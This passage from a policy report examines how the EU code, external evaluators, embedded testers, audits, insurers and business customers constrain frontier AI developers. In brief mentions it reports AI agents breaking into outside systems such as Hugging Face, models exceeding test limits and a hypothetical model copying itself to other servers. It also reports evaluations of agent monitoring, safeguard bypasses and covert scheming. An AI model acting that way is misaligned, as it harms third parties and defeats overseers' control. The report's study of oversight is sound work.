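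The contents of the frameworks may have changed more. In September 2025, less than two months after announcing that it would sign the code, Google added harmful manipulation to the risks in its framework. The code requires signatories to assess four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Google said the addition built on its own research into manipulation, so the timing is at best weak evidence that the code prompted it. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion as a separate risk in its framework in April 2025, but it accepted a duty to assess harmful manipulation by signing the code.

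The timing at xAI also suggests that the code may have had an influence. The company published a draft framework in February 2025 and missed its own May deadline for the final version. It released that version in August, three weeks after saying it would sign the code's safety chapter. But critics had also been complaining about the missed deadline, and their pressure may have contributed.

Later changes are harder to trace to the code because California passed a law in September 2025 that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. Public versions also show only part of what companies do, because signatories send their full frameworks to the AI Office but the code asks them to publish only a summary, and only where that is needed to deal with systemic risks. Signatories must also tell the AI Office when they change a framework, so the Office can see better than any outsider whether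 one of them has quietly dropped a safeguard.

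## Outside testers who need the developer's permission

Most outsiders who test frontier models see only what the developer agrees to show them. They work for government institutes in Britain and the United States or for small nonprofits, and unlike the EU's AI Office, they can't demand access to a model or fine a company that refuses.

Outside testers who need a developer's permission cannot pay or punish it. Yet by late 2026 some had desks inside Anthropic, and others were starting work at OpenAI. Their progress helps show how far expertise and reputation can get an outsider, and how much depends on events that no tester controls.

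### What testers offer, and what they lack

Outside testers can find problems a company's own staff have missed. In July 2025 OpenAI let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, attack ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites for its users. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the team found two security flaws that at first looked harmless, and then a way to exploit them. OpenAI says such work helped it fix weaknesses quickly.

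Government institutes can also draw on classified knowledge. A company cannot lawfully hold much of the information on how nuclear weapons work, so it cannot check on its own whether its model gives that information away. In 2025 Anthropic worked with the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons to build a filter for conversations that might reveal such information.

Outside testers can also make a developer's safety claims more believable. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists increasing trust in its own evaluations as one reason for inviting outside experts. Customers and officials have less reason to believe a company that reports no problems with a model it profits from releasing.

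Outside testers have no right to special access to a developer's models. Without permission, they can only use a public product as any customer would, or download a model whose developer has published its weights. The best-known independent tester is Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley that Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, founded in 2022. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models since 2023. METR produced twelve of them in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic, and the other three covered Chinese models that anyone could download.

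Giving outside testers access can create security risks for the developer. Companies worry that evaluators' staff could take trade secrets to rivals, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained no sensitive information.

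### From the Bletchley pledges to routine testing

In November 2023 political leaders met companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI at Bletchley Park in England and agreed to work together on testing new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from the meeting, calls for tests of potentially harmful abilities both before and after release. But it doesn't specify any model, deadline or minimum level of access, so a company could support it without giving testers anything.

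Britain set up the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, to test frontier AI models. In April 2024 Politico reported that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had yet to give it early access to a new model, and that only Google DeepMind had come close to doing so. Part of the delay may have been technical, since early testers had trouble keeping models running while developers were rebuilding their own systems.

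Access improved within months. In June 2024 Anthropic let the British institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. At the start of August, Sam Altman offered the new American institute early access to OpenAI's next model. As The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* notes, a former safety researcher had recently accused OpenAI of breaking its promise to provide computing power for safety work, so Altman had a reason to want outside approval. On 29 August the American institute, which the Trump administration later renamed CAISI, announced voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release.

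By July 2025, early access had become fairly routine at OpenAI. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, the company named both government institutes and three private groups as testers of its o3 model.

Testers still had little say over when a model came out. In April 2026 the British institute took six hours to find a general way round the safeguards of GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testing had confirmed this, but the institute could not verify the final version itself. So OpenAI got expert help in finding a serious weakness and still decided whether its own fix was good enough.

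### Two evaluations with deeper access

Tests of a finished model reveal little about how a company uses AI internally. In a pilot from February to March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR look further by each giving it access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

Two projects later in the year examined developers' internal work in more depth. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR also studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

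| | Monitoring test at OpenAI | Research speed study at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2026 | 21 July to 11 August | 12 August to 29 October |
| Access | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort and OpenAI's own devices | Data on training and computing, results from unreleased models, and staff interviews |
| Publication | A broad summary, which OpenAI could redact without the testers disclosing what it had removed | A public report, from which Anthropic could remove non-public information |
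| Changes by the developer | OpenAI says it fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards it was using | Anthropic promised its own analysis and new safety measures |

OpenAI received a 61-page report on its monitoring system. METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's repairs when they published their summary in October, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's word that the repairs work.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, replied that METR had been free to reach its own conclusions. But he wrote, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing exactly what was speeding up the research would have revealed commercial secrets and helped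 rivals go faster. This defence is reasonable, but a company with something to hide could also use it.

In both projects the developer learned far more than the public did. That is enough to help a willing company find its mistakes, but it gives the tester much less leverage over an unwilling one, because customers, officials and investors cannot react to evidence they have not seen.

### A pause at Anthropic and a short visit to OpenAI

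Developers can also withdraw access. On 23 July 2026 Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations, a week before it disclosed that three Claude models had got into real computer systems during tests. By 31 August it had resumed the evaluations with new controls, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* (2026).

The pause was probably sensible. Some cyber tests lower a model's safeguards to measure what it can do, and OpenAI (2026) reported in August that models had gone beyond the intended limits in tests by two of its outside partners. But the testers had no way to appeal, and a developer could cite the same reason to keep them out longer than safety required.

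After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let two METR employees and a Redwood researcher investigate on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they initially had two days, and that OpenAI then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's.

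METR had tried to influence the terms of such investigations. In late July it published a list of the questions outsiders should answer after an incident and the access they might need. OpenAI still decided how long the outside investigators could stay.

### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company with access like an employee's. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. On 29 September executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed an accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices.

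The accord is voluntary, and its promises did not specify how companies would fund evaluators, what evaluators could see or how they would report, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). A company could arguably honour the accord by hiring a friendly firm for a brief review.

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator showed why those details matter. It named the consulting firm Accenture, which it will pay for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Since the Enron scandal, American law has similarly barred accounting firms from selling most consulting services to companies they audit.

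Anthropic came much closer to keeping its promise on 15 October, when it let in six METR employees. They have company computers, office space and access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its findings without approval, though Anthropic may remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of how its models are built.

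METR can also say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* explains. No other evaluator at Anthropic has this level of access. SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit that does narrower reviews, still needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, the day California sued it. The commentator thezvi sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

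| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI chooses which employees it can speak to freely |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks at first, with no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
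| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

None of the four can read the company's internal messages, and none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. These are useful projects with capable evaluators, but they fall well short of what Altman promised in September.

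OpenAI's employees may also hesitate to talk to outside evaluators. In October the company fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them said they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, but employees will be more careful about what they tell evaluators if they believe their former colleagues.

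### Why the companies opened their doors

METR had offered developers free, specialist testing for more than three years before September 2026, and had mostly received limited access to individual models. Its offer changed little that summer, but the developers' agents had broken into other organisations, officials were investigating, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The incidents raised B in the compliance inequality, because outside assurances are more useful to a company when people doubt its own.

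OpenAI linked its November programme to the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord and both chief executives' promises came about two months after the incidents, which were therefore probably the main reason for the timing.

The testers' earlier work mattered too. By late March, before the attack on Hugging Face, METR had spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring systems. McCandlish also says Anthropic began arranging the study of its research speed earlier in the year because it expected progress to accelerate. When the companies wanted outsiders quickly, METR had experienced staff and a record of keeping secrets, so Anthropic could give it access less than five weeks after Amodei's promise. Without such a group, the companies might have relied more on commercial consultants or taken much longer.

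### A proposal for audits, and a law that requires them

Eight months before those promises, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed a more regular system in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Auditors would use non-public information to check a developer's safety and security claims, and would examine the whole company as well as its models. They would look at misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI.

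The proposal describes four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

1. At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess particular systems.
2. At level 2 they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company.
3. Level 3 would give greater confidence still, but is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
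4. Level 4, which is also out of reach for now, would let auditors rule out any significant deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 soon for the most advanced developers. METR's arrangement with Anthropic looks closer to level 2, while OpenAI's narrower projects look closer to level 1.

They expect companies to agree partly for commercial reasons. Businesses in fields such as health could adopt AI with more confidence if an auditor had checked it, and investors would have better information. Governments could require audits from their suppliers, and insurers might also want them. The proposal is also designed to keep C low, for example by letting only a few auditors read the most sensitive material, on site and under strict confidentiality. Companies already share secrets in this way with financial auditors and potential buyers.

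The commercial argument is weakest for the most successful developers, whose sales have grown very fast without such audits. Anthropic earns so little from government agencies that a purchasing rule alone would hardly persuade it to accept a demanding audit. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could gain work if audits became common.

An Illinois law will require the developers it covers to undergo annual audits from 2028. They will no longer be able to legally refuse an audit because they think the trouble outweighs the benefits. A legal duty can also bind a developer's competitors at the same time.

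But compulsory audits can still be shallow. If developers can choose lenient auditors and keep the questions narrow, they can formally comply without learning or revealing much. The remedies in the January proposal would be more important if the law required audits. They include standard terms that stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and a body that could remove an auditor's accreditation.

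### Whether testers soften their findings

A tester that wants to be invited back has a reason to go easy on the developer. The developer can also keep control over what the tester publishes. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published summary. METR (2026) said it had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential information, and that it had not changed its conclusions or tone in response to their review. But it warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. The public should therefore not rely on the test as formal oversight.

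METR is less dependent on developers than many evaluators are. It accepts no payment for this work, and donors committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026. However, companies give it free use of their models, which helps with its other research.

METR has also published criticism and kept its access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. It agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, but found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report. Five months after the review, Anthropic gave METR six desks.

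The study of Anthropic's research speed is weaker evidence of METR's independence. It appeared in early November, shortly before the company's stock market listing, and concluded that progress was about twice as fast as before. Ajeya Cotra of METR then said that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. These findings were awkward for a company about to sell shares, but evidence of rapid progress also supported Amodei, who had already been calling for a slower pace across the industry.

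A developer also has a selfish reason to let testers publish freely. Suppose one new model in five has a serious problem, and a good tester finds the problem 80 per cent of the time. If the tester publishes everything it finds, a model with a clean report has about a 5 per cent chance of a serious problem. If softening or censorship hides half of what the tester finds, that chance rises to 13 per cent. Readers who know the terms of the testing will give the clean report less weight, so the developer gains less credibility from it. This incentive protects the public only if those terms are public.

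Developers can also avoid bad news by narrowing the questions an evaluator investigates, which is harder to notice than a softened conclusion. An honest evaluator can answer every question in its contract while the company keeps it away from the most worrying ones. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI partly guards against this. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

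## Insurers and business customers of AI developers

Outside testers need a developer's permission, but insurers and business customers have bargaining power. An insurer can refuse to cover a developer that skips a safety measure, and a customer can refuse to buy from it. Insurers already set such conditions elsewhere, and some cyber insurers cover a company only if its staff need more than a password to log in.

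### When insurance makes a company more careful

Insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else pays for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers reduce accidents despite this and applies the answer to frontier AI. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and could gain from the paper's recommendations.

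Suppose a developer has a 2 per cent chance each year of an accident that would cost it $2 billion, and a $10 million safety measure would halve that chance. Without insurance, the measure saves the developer an expected $20 million a year, so it is worth buying. With full cover at a flat premium, the insurer gets that saving, so the developer drops the measure. If the insurer inspects the developer and takes $20 million off the premium for using the measure, the developer adopts it again, but this only restores the incentive it had without insurance.

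Insurance reduces harm overall only if something was already making the developer too careless. Suppose the developer wrongly believes the chance of an accident is 0.2 per cent. The measure would seem to save only $2 million, so the developer would not buy it if uninsured, while an insurer's $20 million discount would change its mind. However, it would also think a fair premium of $40 million was ten times too high, so it would probably not buy the insurance.

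Trout therefore starts by looking for reasons why AI developers might take too little care.

| Possible reason for too little care | Trout's verdict for frontier AI |
|---|---|
| A company that goes bankrupt cannot pay all its victims | Minor. The largest technology companies could pay $20 billion, about the most that insurers could cover, but some startups could not |
| Companies are racing for customers | Serious for rare disasters, because preventing them wins few customers |
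| Rivals can copy safety research | Serious, because the company that does the research pays all the cost up front |
| One company's disaster would damage the whole industry | Serious, because each company bears only part of the damage |
| Companies expect the government to rescue them | A growing problem, but insurance may not do much about it |
| Founders are overconfident | Serious in a young industry with many startups |

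The first conclusion has become stronger since the paper appeared. Trout thought a sudden $20 billion liability might bankrupt Anthropic, but the company has since raised about four times that in its stock market listing.

### Where insurers have succeeded and failed

Even if developers are too careless, insurers may not do the work needed to make them more careful. Trout finds that insurers try hardest to reduce risk when they have a few large policyholders, specialise in one industry and could lose a great deal on a single policy. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that crash-tests vehicles, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags.

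Nuclear power is the paper's main model for AI. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. But insurance did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Afterwards, the plant operators set up their own inspection body and a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders. An operator must belong to the inspection body to buy cover from the mutual, and bad inspections can raise the operator's premium. The inspectors once got a plant owner's chief executive dismissed by passing damaging information to the federal regulator. That regulator can revoke a plant's licence, but AI developers don't need a licence to operate.

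Other insurers have helped clients comply only formally, by avoiding blame instead of preventing harm. Some cyber insurers hire lawyers who keep damaging findings about a break-in confidential, and some employment insurers mainly coach companies on avoiding lawsuits.

Insurers also handle unforeseen dangers badly. They coped with the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which cost them about $3 billion, but after the 11 September 2001 attacks, affordable terrorism cover disappeared until the government agreed to share the losses. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 may help insurers price that danger, since they now know it exists.

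### Insurers mostly exclude AI

In 2025 AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators to let them exclude AI risks from corporate policies, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions (*The coverage gap*, in the newsletter aicentral). Standard wording for excluding generative AI took effect in January 2026 (National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*). By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

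Insurers worry that one faulty model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 related claims.

An insurer that excludes AI accidents has no influence over a company's precautions against them, because it won't pay for an accident however careful the company is. This means that p equals q in the compliance inequality. Specialised AI policies give insurers more influence. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, insurers often base these policies on simulated tests of how often a model makes mistakes, which amounts to an informal audit.

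Insurers also ask for evaluation results, records of bias tests and rules on when a person must approve a decision. Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026) explains that a company's answers can become warranties, so the insurer can refuse a claim if an answer turns out to be false. This makes false answers risky, but it also encourages companies to promise as little as they can.

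These policies are tiny relative to the size of the largest developers. The reinsurer Munich Re covers AI errors up to $50 million, which Anthropic earned in about seven hours at its July run rate. The head of the AI insurer Testudo told Hindustan Times that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). Insurers are therefore turning developers away for the largest risks, and so cannot use that cover to set conditions.

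### Self-insurance as a way to refuse

Even if insurers offered enough cover, a rich developer could refuse their conditions and pay for its own accidents. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money for this and had discussed creating a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. A captive has little independence, so it would be very unlikely to deny its parent cover for releasing a model too early.

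Trout estimates that insurers would charge 6 to 10 per cent of the sum insured for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover. At 8 per cent, a $300 million policy costs $24 million a year. If the developer thinks it has a 2 per cent chance each year of losing the full amount, its expected payout is only $6 million a year. A company with billions in cash has little reason to pay the extra $18 million, even if the policy sets no safety conditions. It may still buy some cover to reassure investors or because business clients insist on it.

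Liability law affects how much insurers can achieve, because a liability insurer pays only when its client is legally responsible. In negligence cases, courts often compare a company's precautions with normal practice in its industry. An insurer that covers the whole industry may therefore prefer that normal practice stay undemanding, since a higher standard would expose more of its clients to claims. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm even if it took normal precautions, so the insurer has more reason to prevent accidents and less to gain from legal manoeuvres.

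Developers would find it much harder to refuse insurers' terms if the law required them to carry insurance. Trout proposes that the few most advanced developers carry at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, including attacks on critical infrastructure and harm from biological weapons. Cover from an insurer that the developer owns would not count. A developer that nobody would insure could not legally operate, so insurers would hold something close to consent power.

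Trout expects insurers to be reluctant to write policies much above $500 million. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and would threaten to make insurers provide the cover jointly if the developers did not. A mutual could draw on the developers' own experts, but companies that all want to release models quickly might agree on lenient rules. Insurers would also struggle to tell which developer was safest. They could still require particular precautions, or charge by the size of the business, which would discourage growth more than carelessness. No policy could compensate anyone for human extinction, though Trout hopes that measures against smaller catastrophes would also reduce that risk.

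### Why customers pay for a safer model

As insurers exclude AI from ordinary policies, more businesses have to pay for its mistakes themselves, which gives them more reason to want safer AI. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses this pressure with an economic model of one developer and several competing firms that use its AI. The firms might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. In the main version, the agencies, not the developer, pay directly for these mistakes.

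The developer first decides how much safety training to do and then negotiates a fee with each firm. Each firm can add more safety training before the firms compete for customers. A safer model saves the firms money, so the developer can charge them more for it.

In a simplified case, a firm's losses from accidents equal S divided by the total units of safety training, whether the developer or the firm provides them. If each unit costs the firm λ, it adds training until the total reaches √(S/λ). Suppose S is $1.6 million and λ is $4,000. The firm stops when the total reaches 20 units, because the twentieth saves it about $4,200 and the next would save only about $3,800.

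If the developer provides 1 unit, the firm buys the other 19 for $76,000. If the developer provides 12, the firm buys only 8 and saves $44,000. With equal bargaining power and a flat fee, the developer can charge the firm half of that saving, $22,000. Ten such firms would pay the developer an extra $220,000. If the additional training costs the developer $300,000, the developer will not provide it, although the firms would together save $440,000. They would gain by paying for it together, but each negotiates its fee separately.

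Competition makes the firms themselves invest more in safety, because a firm with fewer accidents takes business from its rivals. With ten firms selling moderately similar products (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1), three-quarters of what a firm gains from fewer accidents comes at its rivals' expense. Firms maximising their joint profit would each invest 10 units instead of 20. But more competition can also reduce safety by leaving each firm with less profit to protect. With twenty firms instead of ten, each would invest about 15 units.

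### Fines, audits and subsidies

The table compares government policies using the same example. It assumes that the developer provides only 1 unit of training unless an audit requires more.

| Policy | Total training | Each firm's training bill | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 units | $76,000 | |
| Audit requires 12 units from the developer | 20 units | $32,000 | Firms cut their own training by as much as the developer adds |
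| Audit requires 30 units from the developer | 30 units | Nothing | The developer may leave the market |
| Firms' products must have 30 units | 30 units | $116,000 | Firms may stop using the AI |
| Fines raise accident losses to 2.25 times their old level | 30 units | $116,000 | Firms also pay the fines |
| Subsidy pays five-ninths of firms' training costs | 30 units | About $52,000 | Costs the public about $64,000 per firm |

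A modest audit of the developer therefore changes who pays for safety without making the firms' products safer. A strict audit makes them safer, but the developer may not recover its costs.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that the firms are identical, that regulators enforce every rule perfectly, that AI does not let one firm drive the others out, and that more safety training always reduces accidents and never makes the model less useful. The assumption of a single developer may matter most, because real customers can switch between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Competition might force these companies to make their models safer without charging more. Tsoy does not test this theory on real companies.

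### What customers have changed

Developers have changed their terms where business customers risked losses of their own. In March 2023 OpenAI stopped training its models on data that businesses sent through its API, unless the businesses agreed. That September Microsoft promised to pay if customers faced copyright claims over what its AI assistants produced, and OpenAI made a similar promise in November. Microsoft required customers to use its built-in safety filters, much as an insurer sets conditions on the customers it covers.

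These changes addressed worries that many customers shared, so they are not clear evidence that one customer can change a developer's conduct. A bank that spends $20 million a year on AI would provide only 0.03 per cent of the revenue of a developer with an annual run rate of $65 billion. It might get special terms for its own data, but it could hardly delay a new model. Large contracts are usually confidential, so outsiders would rarely know if a customer had got a developer to test a model more carefully. Customers do not always want more safeguards either, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed.

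Customers have the most reason to press for safety when they would pay for the accident. A tribunal made Air Canada honour a discount that its chatbot had invented, which gives any airline a reason to want a more reliable model. Wolf River Electric, an American solar company, says Google's AI search summaries made false claims about it. It was not buying those summaries, so it could not demand better ones as a customer. It sued Google for at least $110 million.

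Customers have even less influence over accidents that happen before a model goes on sale. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so no customer had bought the models involved. Seven months earlier, Trout had given a similar example of a catastrophe that insurance might help prevent, in which a model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits serious cybercrimes. A duty to insure against such accidents would give developers a financial reason to test more carefully, even if their customers never asked about testing.
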